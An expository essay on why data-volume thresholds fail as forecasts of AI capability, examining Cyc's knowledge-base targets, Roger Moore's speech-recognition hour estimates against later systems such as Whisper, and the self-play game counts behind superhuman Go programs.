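# Data-volume thresholds as forecasts of AI capability, and why they keep failing

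## What a data-volume forecast claims and how it can be wrong

A data-volume threshold is the amount of data or training at which somebody predicts that a machine will acquire a named ability. Researchers and executives have set such thresholds for speech recognition (hours of audio), the board game Go (games played), self-driving cars (miles) and language models (words of text). An older and simpler case is Cyc, a project that the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down by hand, in a form that a computer can reason with, facts too obvious for people to state, such as that people cannot eat while asleep. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, expected a significant gain in performance from a base of under a million "frames", each a record of one concept. They estimated that entering the frames would take about a decade and 200 person-years,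 and cost $50 million. Once the program knew enough, they expected it to learn faster by reading than its staff could type, and to know about as much as a human being after roughly another decade. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, counted tens of millions of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years of labour. Staff still checked each assertion by hand, and Lenat and Marcus rated Cyc's command of English below ChatGPT's.

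Lenat and Feigenbaum made their forecast cautiously. They ranked their conclusions by confidence and claimed only "suggestive evidence" that anyone could carry out the programme before 2000. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, recalled starting with "little chance of success". But the threshold changed over time. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, put the base at about half a million entries and expected it to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again by the end of 1994, to about fifty million. At roughly that point, it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts. (Lenat's joking answer to the title was "September 1, 1994".) By 1995 the team had entered about a million axioms. Lenat now described a million as the critical mass they had planned on from the beginning, and had high hopes for machine learning over the next ten years. In 2009, *Methods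 of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System*, by Curtis, Baxter and colleagues, still described a prototype, built for a US defence research programme on whether learning from text was feasible at all.

### The parts of a forecast

The Cyc forecast has five parts: a unit (frames), a quantity (under a million), a method that the forecaster assumes will stay the same, a capability that is supposed to arrive, and a test that decides whether it has arrived. Predicting a date also requires guessing how fast the data will accumulate. Lenat's 1989 guess of hundredfold growth in about five years was far too high, if entries and axioms are at all comparable.

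Counts of assertions are hard to compare. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations in 1995. One general rule that professions are mostly separate, plus a thousand rules such as "surgeons are doctors", can replace a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". The same knowledge can therefore take about a thousand assertions or about a million, depending on how efficiently people write it. Lenat concluded that the precise number of assertions was "a red herring". That view is reasonable for someone building the system, but it undermines any forecast that names a million assertions as the critical mass.

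An unclear unit also makes it harder to judge whether a threshold has been reached. By 1995, Cyc had a million axioms but only about 100,000 concepts, which are closer to the frames of 1987. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, now advertises millions of "collections and concepts" and more than 25 million axioms, so Cyc has passed the 1987 figure on either count. It may never have reached the fifty million entries of 1989, since Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, gives 30 million rules. Units in other fields are also inconsistent. A mile in Elon Musk's ten-billion-mile figure for Tesla might be on an empty motorway or on the street outside a school at closing time.

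The method is the part that forecasters most often leave unstated. Lenat and Feigenbaum did state theirs, hypothesising that knowledge was the bottleneck and that intelligent behaviour required no sophisticated, as yet unknown control structure. The Cyc team later had to replace frames with a much more expressive logical language, because frames handled sentences about what someone believes or wants poorly. The number of specialised reasoning modules also grew, from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 in 2023, by Lenat and Marcus's count. The team switched off the general-purpose theorem prover after it timed out on over a million queries in a row. None of this proves that a better reasoner would have let Cyc read, but the threshold of a million frames always depended on how the frames were used. Changing the method changes data efficiency, which is how much ability a method gets from a given amount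 of data, and so changes the threshold.

The 1987 milestone was better than most, since one could in principle measure whether reading adds sound knowledge faster than hand-entry does. But Lenat and Feigenbaum did not specify which texts the program should read or what error rate was tolerable. Their description of the end state, "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge", is even vaguer. Without an agreed test, a project can spend a long time approaching its milestone, and in 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point".

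### Where the number comes from

Cyc's million came from a comparison with human experience. Lenat and Feigenbaum offered three estimates. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, supposed that a person lays down four long-term memories an hour, which gives 800,000 over the 200,000 hours from birth to age 21. The Cyc team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each and got 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project allowed one frame for each of 200,000 words in each of a few languages. All three estimate how much a person knows or how much a reference work covers, so their agreement is not evidence of how much a program must hold before it can learn from a page of text. Lenat and Feigenbaum also knew of much larger figures, which people had reached by counting brain cells or the pixels in mental images, but set them aside because nobody could say what they meant.

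Lenat and Feigenbaum then argued that a system would need only 20 to 50 percent of the million. Someone who explains a thing by analogy compares it to a familiar concept. If useful analogies are spread evenly across the concepts people use this way, a listener who knows 30 percent of those concepts has about a 30 percent chance of knowing the one chosen. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that they assumed this even spread because they lacked data.

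Any human comparison is weak because it counts what a person takes in but not what the person started with. Lenat and Feigenbaum also conceded that newborn brains are far from blank. A child's 200,000 hours add to whatever evolution supplied. A program that starts without that could need far more data, or it could use the data differently and need less.

A forecaster who has measurements can instead use a learning curve, a graph or formula that gives a system's error as a function of the amount of training data, and extend it until it reaches the target. The speech researcher Roger Moore did this in 2003 to estimate how many hours of training data a recogniser would need to match a human listener. The result is a learning requirement, the amount of data that a given method needs to acquire an ability. Cyc had no such curve. The 1987 paper contains a graph in which learning by reading overtakes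 hand-coding as knowledge grows, but it is a sketch without data points. The 1989 paper reports that each new fact took less and less work to enter, but that trend is evidence about entering facts by hand, not about learning by reading.

Some thresholds are statistical proof requirements, meaning the amount of observation needed to show that a system *already* has an ability. This amount depends on how rare the relevant failures are and how sure the observer wants to be. A system might reach the desired standard early and still need an enormous trial to demonstrate it, because it takes a long time to confirm that failures are rare. People easily mistake a proof requirement for a learning requirement, the amount of data a system needs to acquire the ability, because both are measured in the same unit. They then confuse the size of the trial with the size of the training set.

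The remaining source of a threshold is the record of one past system. A machine reached the ability after training on a certain amount of data, and forecasters treat that amount as what the ability requires. The figure comes from an observation, but it shows only that the amount was enough for one method on one occasion. The builders may have kept training well after the ability appeared, or used a wasteful method because data was easy to get.

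### The arithmetic of extrapolation

Of these origins the learning curve is the most respectable, and it is also the one in which small mistakes grow fastest. In many uses the curve is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor:

error = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the amount of training data, a sets the overall level of error, and the exponent b sets how steeply the error falls as data grows. Solving for the data gives N = (a / error)^(1/b). Dividing the error by k therefore requires k^(1/b) times as much data, whatever the value of a. For example, halving the error requires 2^(1/b) times as much data.

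| Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 100 times |
| 0.3 | about 10 times | about 2,150 times |
| 0.12 | about 320 times | about 215 million times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

The bottom two rows are the most worrying, because an engineer with a handful of noisy measurements could easily fail to tell an exponent of 0.10 from one of 0.12. For a tenfold cut in error, those two exponents give data requirements about 46 times apart. The effect on a forecast date depends on how the data grows. If the total doubles every year, a factor of 46 is a difference of about five and a half years. If it grows by a fixed amount every year, starting from little, the wait becomes about 46 times as long.

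A forecast from a shallow curve is just as sensitive to the choice of test. At b = 0.1, moving the pass mark from 5 percent errors to 4 percent multiplies the data required by about nine. Two people who agree on every measurement can therefore forecast very different thresholds because one of them compares the machine with a slightly better human listener.

The other common shape is the log-linear curve, in which each tenfold increase in data subtracts the same number of percentage points from the error:

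error = c − d × log₁₀(N)

Here c is the error at N = 1, and d is the number of points of error that each tenfold increase in data removes. Removing k points requires 10^(k/d) times as much data. Removing another 20 points therefore requires 10,000 times as much data if d is 5, and 100,000 times as much if d is 4.

Early measurements may not show which shape applies. Suppose a system makes 20 percent errors after 1,000 training examples and 10 percent after 10,000. A power law with b of about 0.3 fits both points, and so does a log-linear curve with a slope of 10. For a target of 5 percent errors, the power law gives 100,000 examples and the log-linear curve about 32,000, which is a tolerable disagreement. For a target of 2 percent, they give 2.1 million and 63,000. The log-linear curve reaches zero errors at 100,000 examples and goes negative after that, so it can hold only over a limited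 range. The power law never reaches zero. Real error rates may level off sooner than either formula allows, because some test answers are wrong or the input lacks the necessary information, and a target below that floor has no data-volume threshold.

### "Needed", "enough" and three ways to be wrong

"It will take a million" can mean that a million is necessary or that a million is sufficient. The first claim is wrong if a system succeeds with far less data, and the second is wrong if a system reaches a million and still lacks the ability. Most forecasters do not say which they mean. Lenat drew the distinction in 1995, when discussing lifelike characters for computer games. He described the knowledge already in Cyc as a necessary component and said the knowledge still to come would be "close to a sufficient component".

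In the cases that follow, a threshold can fail in three ways, and each has a short name here.

A forecast is a **miss** when the quantity is reached but the milestone is not. Cyc is a miss if we take a million frames or axioms as the threshold at which learning by reading would take over. A defender can still point to the 1989 figure of fifty million, since a threshold that moves usually has a version that nobody has tested yet.

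A **bypass** occurs when a system reaches the milestone with far less data than the forecast stated. Usually someone has found a more data-efficient method, or the stated number was only what a proof required or what a past system had used. Cyc is a similar case. Lenat held in 1989 that "human-scale learning demands a human-scale amount of knowledge", and the project was based on the view that people would have to enter the first large stock of knowledge by hand. Language models became fluent without that stock. They trained on vast amounts of text, so this did not save data overall, but hand-written facts proved unnecessary for conversation. Lenat and Marcus objected in 2023 that the chatbots of the time were mostly "remembering and espousing", which is a criticism of their understanding rather than their fluency.

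In a **coincidence**, the quantity and the milestone arrive together, but for reasons the forecast did not give. This is the hardest failure to catch because it looks like success. Cyc came close to one. Lenat and Marcus proposed that a language model translate English sentences into Cyc's logical language, with Cyc correcting the result. GPT-3's first attempt looked nearly right to the Cyc team until they noticed, among other mistakes, that it had a date touching a blue object. If a later model had done the job well, Cyc would have begun to learn by reading with tens of millions of assertions already in place, and someone would surely have claimed that the critical mass was real and that Lenat had only predicted it too early. To check that claim, one would have to pair the same language model with a much smaller Cyc and see whether that version read any worse.

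## Speech recognition: the hours needed to match a human listener

In the early 2000s, speech researchers were asking for ever larger collections of recordings to train their systems, from 50 hours to 500 to 5,000. Roger Moore, of the British company 20/20 Speech, estimated in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003) that a recogniser would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours to do as well as a human listener. Unlike the Cyc team, Moore had measurements to work from, but the largest training set behind his estimate held 140 hours.

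The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared the error rates of machines and people on six collections of speech, and found that the machines' were often more than ten times as high. On strings of spoken digits, the best machine got 0.72% of strings wrong, against 0.009% for careful listeners. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, the word error rate was 43% for the machine and about 4% for people. Casual speech caused much of the machines' difficulty. In one experiment that Lippmann described, people held a conversation and then read a transcript of it aloud. The machine's error rate was 52.6% on the conversation and 28.8% on the reading.

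### Moore's calculation

Few researchers had published error rates for several sizes of training set. Moore found some in two papers by Lori Lamel and colleagues, who built recognisers for broadcast news. In the 2000 paper, Lamel's team used an existing recogniser to transcribe raw audio, then trained a new system on the transcripts. They tried this with unfiltered transcripts and with transcripts filtered using closed captions.

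| Hours, filtered | Word error rate | Hours, unfiltered | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.7% | 8 | 26.4% |
| 13 | 23.7% | 17 | 25.2% |
| 21 | 22.5% | 28 | 24.3% |
| 57 | 21.1% | 76 | 22.4% |
| 108 | 19.9% | 140 | 21.0% |

Moore plotted the error against the logarithm of the hours of training audio and got two nearly straight lines with the same slope. When he extended them, they approached zero error at 3 million to 10 million hours. The second paper, from 2002, also covered audio that people had transcribed, and from its results he estimated 600,000 to 800,000 hours.

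For comparison, Moore estimated how much speech a person hears. A Dutch thesis had found that a young baby hears about 20 minutes of speech directed at it each day, and an American study of 42 families suggested about 800 hours a year for a child of two or three. Moore found no published figures for adults, so he assumed two hours a day of listening in conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television, or about 2,000 hours a year. On these assumptions, a person has heard about 1,000 hours by the age of two, 10,000 by ten, 100,000 by fifty and 150,000 by eighty. Ten-year-olds recognise speech well, but on Lamel's curves a machine trained on the same 10,000 hours would still get between 10% and 20% of words wrong, and would need 4 to 70 lifetimes of listening to get close to zero.

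The estimates in lifetimes are less firm than those in hours. In *There's No Data Like More Data*, a first version of the argument from 2001, Moore gave the same upper figure of 10 million hours but equated it with 100 lifetimes. Two years later, Moore equated it with 70, having allowed for a longer life and more time for radio and television.

Moore's forecast applied only if the method stayed the same. He wrote that "current techniques" would need two to three orders of magnitude more data than a human being. He meant this as a reason to stop relying on data alone and find an approach that would change the slope of the curves, not as a proposal to collect 10 million hours.

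Moore's readers did not always keep that condition. *On Integrating Insights from Human Speech Perception into Automatic Speech Recognition* (Dusan and Rabiner, 2005) reported that many researchers thought matching people would take new discoveries, while a more conservative group thought far more training data would be enough. *Reaching over the gap* (Scharenborg, 2007) cited Moore for the view that more data would not bring recognisers even close to human performance, and added that progress was levelling off below it. Moore's straight lines imply no such ceiling, because they continue down to zero error, though very slowly.

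### Two curves through the same points

Whether the lines really are straight matters enormously. Lamel's filtered results run from 25.7% errors at 6 hours to 19.9% at 108 hours. A log-linear curve through those two points is

error = 25.7 − 4.62 × log₁₀(N / 6)

and a power law through them is

error = 25.7 × (N / 6)^(−0.0885)

where N is the number of hours and the error is in percent. To get down to 5% errors, the log-linear curve needs about 4.48 tenfold increases on 6 hours, which comes to roughly 180,000 hours. The power law needs 6 × (25.7 / 5)^(1/0.0885) hours, or about 650 million. On Moore's scale, the first is a little over one lifetime of listening and the second is more than 4,000.

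| Hours | Measured error | Log-linear curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 23.7% | 24.1% | 24.0% |
| 21 | 22.5% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| 57 | 21.1% | 21.2% | 21.1% |
| 1,000 | | 15.4% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| 180,000 | | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| 5,000,000 | | below zero | 7.7% |

The scatter in Lamel's measurements is larger than the difference between the curves, so the data can't show which curve is right. Between 6 and 108 hours, the curves differ by at most a fifth of a percentage point, but both miss the measured error at 21 hours by at least half a point. Even at 1,000 hours, nine times the largest filtered run, they are less than a point apart. Someone with 10,000 hours of transcribed broadcasts could probably have determined which was right, but in 2003 researchers were still asking for 5,000 hours.

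In the 2001 version, Moore defended the extrapolation by noting that the filtered and unfiltered lines stayed parallel across four orders of magnitude, which he took as a sign of stability. But there were no measurements beyond 140 hours, and any two straight lines with the same slope stay parallel however far one extends them.

In Lamel's 2002 results, error rates with human-transcribed audio were 53.1% at about ten minutes, 33.3% at one hour, 20.7% at 33 hours, 19.1% at 67 and 18.0% at 123. A least-squares line through all five points, against the logarithm of the hours, reaches zero at about 2,700 hours. A line through only the points at 33 and 123 hours reaches zero at about 790,000, which is inside Moore's range. The curve flattens as the data grows, so the estimate depends on which points are used to fit the line. A power law does not fit the whole series either, since its exponent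 falls from 0.29 between the first two points to 0.10 between the last two.

Two of Moore's other choices also affect the number. He used near-zero error as a stand-in for human performance, without a measurement of how well listeners did on these broadcasts. On the log-linear curve above, reaching zero errors takes 2.2 million hours, and reaching a 5% error rate takes a twelfth of that. He also counted only audio, although a recogniser's language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another, learns from written text. In one of Lamel's comparisons, cutting that text from over a billion words to 1.8 million raised the error rate with 135 hours of audio from 23.4% to 37.4%. Moore plotted both series, but gave his threshold only in hours of audio.

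### Parity on a telephone test

Thirteen years after Moore's forecast, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that a Microsoft system had matched people on Switchboard. The system was trained on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech, one three-hundredth of Moore's lowest figure. It got 5.8% of words wrong, compared with 5.9% for professionals at a commercial transcription service, who were given the test recordings without comment as part of their weekly workload. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the system got 11.0% of words wrong and people got 11.3% wrong.

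The training recordings were not new. They came from collections that researchers had built in the 1990s and early 2000s, and error rates on Switchboard had been stuck at around 15% in the mid-2000s, as Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, recalled. The models had changed. The recognisers of Moore's day were hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of short states and use statistics to judge which state best matches each slice of sound. Microsoft kept that skeleton but gave the matching to deep neural networks, which can take in a longer stretch of sound at once, and combined several of them. (One small improvement did come from biology. It encouraged neighbouring units in a network to switch on together, as neurons in the auditory cortex do.)

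Microsoft's team also trained one of its networks on only 300 hours, which gives a rough idea of what the extra audio was worth:

| Training audio and language model | Switchboard error | CallHome error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours, simple language model | 10.0% | 19.2% |
| 300 hours, neural language model | 7.7% | 17.0% |
| 2,000 hours, simple language model | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| 2,000 hours, neural language model | 6.6% | 12.5% |

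On Switchboard, the better language model helped more than nearly seven times as much audio, though on CallHome the extra audio helped more. The language models drew on over 300 million words of text. At Moore's rate of 14 million words a year, an adult would need more than two decades to hear that many.

The table also gives some evidence on whether the new methods produced the different slope Moore called for. A power law through the two Switchboard scores with the neural language model has an exponent of about 0.08, slightly shallower than the 0.0885 in Lamel's filtered data. On CallHome it is about 0.16. Two points from a different kind of speech are weak evidence, but on Switchboard at least, the new methods seem to have lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. That was enough to reach human level with 2,000 hours. Moore had thought about how fast the error falls with data,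 and much less about how far a better model could lower the error for the same amount of data.

Whether this was parity depends on which humans do the transcribing. Lippmann's figure of about 4% had served as the human score on Switchboard for almost twenty years, but Xiong and colleagues could trace it only to a "personal communication". *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), a paper from IBM and the transcription company Appen, reports a more careful test. Three transcribers listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth checked their work. The best of them scored 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system scored 5.5% and 10.3%, close to the human result on Switchboard but far from it on CallHome, where Saon and colleagues called parity "a distant dream". They also found that the systems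 had trained on the voices of 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test.

Later in 2017 Microsoft reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard with the same training data, by adding another type of network and language models that use the whole preceding conversation. That equals the best transcriber in IBM's test but is still above Lippmann's 4%. These results therefore meet a narrow milestone, matching professional transcribers on calls between strangers, most of whose voices are in the system's training data. On CallHome, Microsoft's 2016 system does at least as well as Microsoft's transcribers but worse than IBM's.

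### Ten minutes of transcribed speech

All of this work still used thousands of hours of transcribed speech. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Facebook, moved most of the learning to audio without transcripts. The model converts a recording into a series of short slices, about 20 milliseconds apart, and hides nearly half of them. For each hidden slice, it has to pick out the right sound from among 100 decoys taken from the same utterance. This task teaches the model to form useful representations of speech sounds. The researchers then add a layer that outputs letters and train the model further on a small amount of transcribed speech.

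The model was trained on 53,200 hours of untranscribed audiobooks and ten minutes of transcribed ones (48 clips). Its word error rate was 4.8% on the easier part of LibriSpeech, a standard test that uses recordings of people reading books aloud, and 8.2% on the harder part. With all 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech audio, the error rates fell to 1.8% and 3.3%.

The most useful comparison for data efficiency is between two methods that used about the same amount of untranscribed audio. The previous best method used 100 hours of transcribed audio and had error rates of 4.2% and 8.6%. Baevski and colleagues used one hour and had error rates of 3.9% and 7.6%. Their new training method got slightly better results with a hundredth of the transcribed audio. Moore had called for this kind of progress in 2003, when he asked for methods that make better use of the information in existing data.

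Ten minutes is misleading as a total, however, because the system was also trained on 53,200 hours of audio, which by Moore's reckoning is about what a person has heard by their early thirties. The system also needed text. The ten-minute version got 38.3% of words wrong on a development set without a language model and about 5% wrong with one. Many of the errors were phonetic spellings, such as "coud" for "could" and "litl" for "little", because the model had mostly learned what English sounds like and needed the language model for spelling.

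The wav2vec 2.0 paper showed that accurate recognition of read speech needs very few transcripts, but it did not show that a machine matches a human listener. It compared its system with other recognisers, and a book read aloud is far easier to transcribe than an argument between relatives.

### Whisper, inside Moore's range

OpenAI then took the route that Moore had advised against. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) introduced its Whisper model, which was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio with accompanying transcripts that were not guaranteed to be accurate. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review of the field, attributes Whisper's tolerance of noise, accents and speaking styles to the size and variety of this collection. Even without extra training for a particular test, Whisper is often competitive with systems that have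 had it.

OpenAI's whisper-large-v3 was trained on about 5 million hours of audio. One million hours came with imperfect transcripts, and an earlier Whisper model, large-v2, transcribed the other 4 million. Lamel's team had used a similar method in 2000 with 140 hours.

Both totals fall inside Moore's range of 600,000 to 10 million hours, but this is a coincidence in the sense of the previous section. Moore's range was for hidden Markov models, and Whisper is a large neural network of a type that did not exist in 2003. His curves came from broadcast news, whereas Whisper's hours cover many languages and other tasks. If more than about 12% of the original 680,000 hours were in languages other than English, the English part alone would be below his minimum. His range was also for errors close to zero, which Whisper has not reached.

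The gains from the later version suggest how far off that is. OpenAI reports that it makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2, which was trained on 680,000 hours. If the whole gain came from having about seven times as many hours, the exponent of the power law is between 0.05 and 0.11. Lamel's filtered data gave an exponent within that range, 0.0885. The comparison is crude, because OpenAI also changed the model's input and most of the added transcripts were machine-made. Still, nothing here suggests that the curve has become steep. At exponents this low, halving the remaining errors would take at least several hundred times as much audio.

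In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) directly tested whether Whisper matches a human listener. They gave native British English listeners, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper the same speech in difficult conditions, including background noise. The listeners did better than every system except the large Whisper model, which beat them in every condition except pub noise. This test is closer to what Moore had in mind than a Switchboard score, because handling noise was one of the things people did far better than machines in Lippmann's comparisons. It still covers only one language and a limited set of recordings.

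The listeners and the systems also made different kinds of mistakes. According to the University of Zurich, which publicised the study, listeners who could not make out a whole sentence tended to write down a fragment. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to produce a full, grammatical sentence with the gaps filled by completely wrong information. A missing word and an invented word count equally towards an error rate, but a doctor or a court would much rather have the gap. A system could therefore pass Moore's milestone and still be less useful to them than a person with a higher error rate.

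Moore's estimate of 600,000 hours applied to the recognisers of 2003. Nobody has tested it by training one on that much speech or more, and there is little reason to. Quoted alone, the figure can look like an estimate of what any method would need, but Microsoft used a later method to match professional transcribers on one test with 2,000 hours. Moore's conclusion that the method had to change held up well, though he was less right about the kind of change. In 2001 he had hoped for "more structured models" and warned that the field might be squandering its data, and both Scharenborg and Dusan and Rabiner looked to human hearing for ideas. The models that succeeded owe little to the study of human listeners, and Whisper got much of its strength from the amount of data it was trained on.

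Whisper's totals are of little help for most languages. Baevski and colleagues noted in 2020 that recognisers needed thousands of hours of transcribed speech to reach acceptable accuracy, and that the great majority of the world's nearly 7,000 languages had far less. Four years later, there were still "considerable challenges" in almost all languages other than English, according to the Zurich announcement. The ten-minute result often doesn't help, because it relied on 53,200 hours of English recordings and a large body of English text, and a language with few transcripts often has few recordings and little text as well. The learning requirement for these languages therefore depends on how much a model can carry over from other languages, which can't be estimated from Moore's curves because they come from a single task.

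### What speech researchers expected

Moore also asked his colleagues for dates. Every six years from 1997, he or a co-author gave people at a leading speech recognition workshop a list of possible developments and asked when each would come true. One was that "speech recognition accuracy equals that of the average (individual) human transcriber". Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, collected the answers from five rounds:

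| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 23 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 27 | 19% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 26 | 19% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 15 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 0% |

Between 1997 and 2009, the median date moved fifteen years later. It then moved earlier, to 2030, and was still 2030 in the 2021 survey, five years after Microsoft announced parity. Only 21 people answered the 2021 survey, so it is weak evidence, but half of them evidently did not think that matching humans on Switchboard had settled the matter. The statement does not specify a kind of speech, a level of noise or a language, so respondents had to assume their own.

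The answers were not entirely serious forecasts either. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, reported that one respondent in 2003 predicted human-level accuracy in the year 3827. Answers like that make the average useless, and between the first two surveys it moved seven years earlier while the median moved ten years later. In 1997, another respondent answered every question with "in 10 years", and added that this answer had been valid for 25 years and would be for 25 more. The organisers did not publish the 1997 results because they were so pessimistic that funding agencies might have taken notice.

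A different item on the list comes closer to explaining why the thresholds failed. In 2003, the year he published his range for "current techniques", Moore asked specialists when most recognisers would completely abandon hidden Markov models, then the main technique, for handling sound. The median answer was 2040, and 41% said never. By 2021 the median was 2025 and nobody said never.

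## Go: the games needed to play at superhuman level

A Go program can make its own training data by playing against itself, whereas speech researchers have to collect recordings. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has roughly 250 possible moves each turn, far too many for the kind of search that had worked in chess.

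DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaGo on 30 million positions from games between human experts, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and then improved it through self-play. That is roughly 150,000 human games, at about 200 moves a game. In March 2016 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a top professional when it defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

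AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned. A single neural network takes in the board and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network, and this search usually finds a stronger move than the network's first choice. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search's results and its estimates better match the game's outcome. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. Because the program plays against itself, it always has a well-matched opponent and can learn, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) put it in *AlphaGo Zero*, "from the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo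 itself".

DeepMind reported two training runs of AlphaGo Zero. In the first, it played 4.9 million games in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had overtaken that version after 36 hours, or about 2.5 million games if the pace was steady. The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero therefore reached superhuman play long before 29 million games, a total that reflects how long DeepMind continued training.

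DeepMind also showed how much the method matters by training four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games. Switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, and merging AlphaGo's two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, while the combined gain of about 1,200 points is enough to win about 999 games in 1,000.

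### 1,700 years on one graphics card

Two days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, the Go programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto worked out how long it would take to repeat the result at home. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, reported rebuilding the larger network and timing it on a GTX 1080 Ti, then one of the best consumer graphics cards. The card evaluated 16,000 positions in 93 seconds. The rest is multiplication:

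- 1,600 evaluations per move take 9.3 seconds (DeepMind needed 0.4).
- 200 moves per game take 1,860 seconds, or 31 minutes.
- 29 million games take about 54 billion seconds, or 1,700 years.

Pascutto wanted to share the work among volunteers, but expected about 10 to join, or 80 with a lot of luck. The work would still take 170 years with 10 volunteers, or 20 years with 80. He hoped someone would tell him he had missed a factor of 100 or more in his estimate.

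Pascutto's arithmetic was correct, and 29 million games was the right starting point for estimating how long it would take to replicate DeepMind's final result. Treating that estimate as a forecast of when amateurs could have a superhuman program assumes that such a program requires 29 million games, each played with the same network and the same amount of search. The same calculation gives about 290 years for the 4.9 million games of the shorter run.

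People who replied questioned the other assumptions. One programmer suggested a network half as deep and half as wide, which would need about an eighth of the computation. Pascutto agreed and added that a quarter of the search might be enough, which would reduce the computation by a factor of 32 in total. At that rate, 4.9 million games would take nine years on one card, or 11 months for ten people with one card each. Less than five hours after posting the figure of 1,700 years, Pascutto wrote that ten people could probably get some results in a few months.

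### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

Pascutto went ahead with the volunteer project and called it Leela Zero. Contributors donated time on their own graphics cards (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020). By April 2018, six months after the mailing-list post, Leela Zero was the strongest open-source Go program, according to *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which counted it as superhuman by early 2019.

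ELF OpenGo was Facebook's attempt to reproduce DeepMind's work, and it had far more hardware. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, who had no time limit and earned extra money for winning. It also beat Leela Zero's April 2018 network by 980 games to 18. For the main run, Tian and colleagues used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for 16 days and generated about 20 million games. The program reached superhuman level after nine days, or about 11 million games if it generated them at a steady pace. They thought half the training steps might have given similar strength.

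David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, then built KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), he reported that it overtook ELF OpenGo's final version after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs of the same model.

| Run | Self-play games | Hardware for self-play | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | not stated | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | not stated | 40 days |
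| ELF OpenGo | about 20 million | 2,000 GPUs | 16 days |
| KataGo | 4.2 million | at most 28 GPUs | 19 days |

By Wu's count, KataGo used 1.4 GPU-years of computation and ELF OpenGo used 74, about 50 times as much. KataGo played about a fifth as many games, so most of the saving came from using less computation per game. It started with a very small network, which Wu enlarged in stages, and it played some games on smaller boards. Like Cyc's assertions, games are therefore not a uniform unit.

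To see which changes mattered, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out one improvement each time, and estimated how much longer training then took to reach the same strength:

| Change | What it does | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | The network also predicts who will hold each point of the board, and the final margin | 1.65 times |
| Global pooling | The network can use information from the whole board when judging one area | 1.60 times |
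| Go-specific inputs | The program gives the network some facts about the position, such as which stones are easy to capture | 1.55 times |
| Varying the search | The program searches deeply on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the reply | The network also predicts the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
| Forced exploration | The search tries more unlikely moves, and Wu's method removes the failures from the training data | 1.25 times |

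These multiply to about 9. Wu suspected the true figure was higher, because several of the changes were becoming more useful as the runs went on. Wu also attributed part of the remaining gap to engineering.

The ownership target shows most clearly how a program can learn more from the same game. In AlphaGo Zero's method, the only information the network gets about the outcome of a 200-move game is who won. If the program lost because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't identify that corner. KataGo's network also has to predict the owner of each of the 361 points, so training can correct its judgment of that corner directly.

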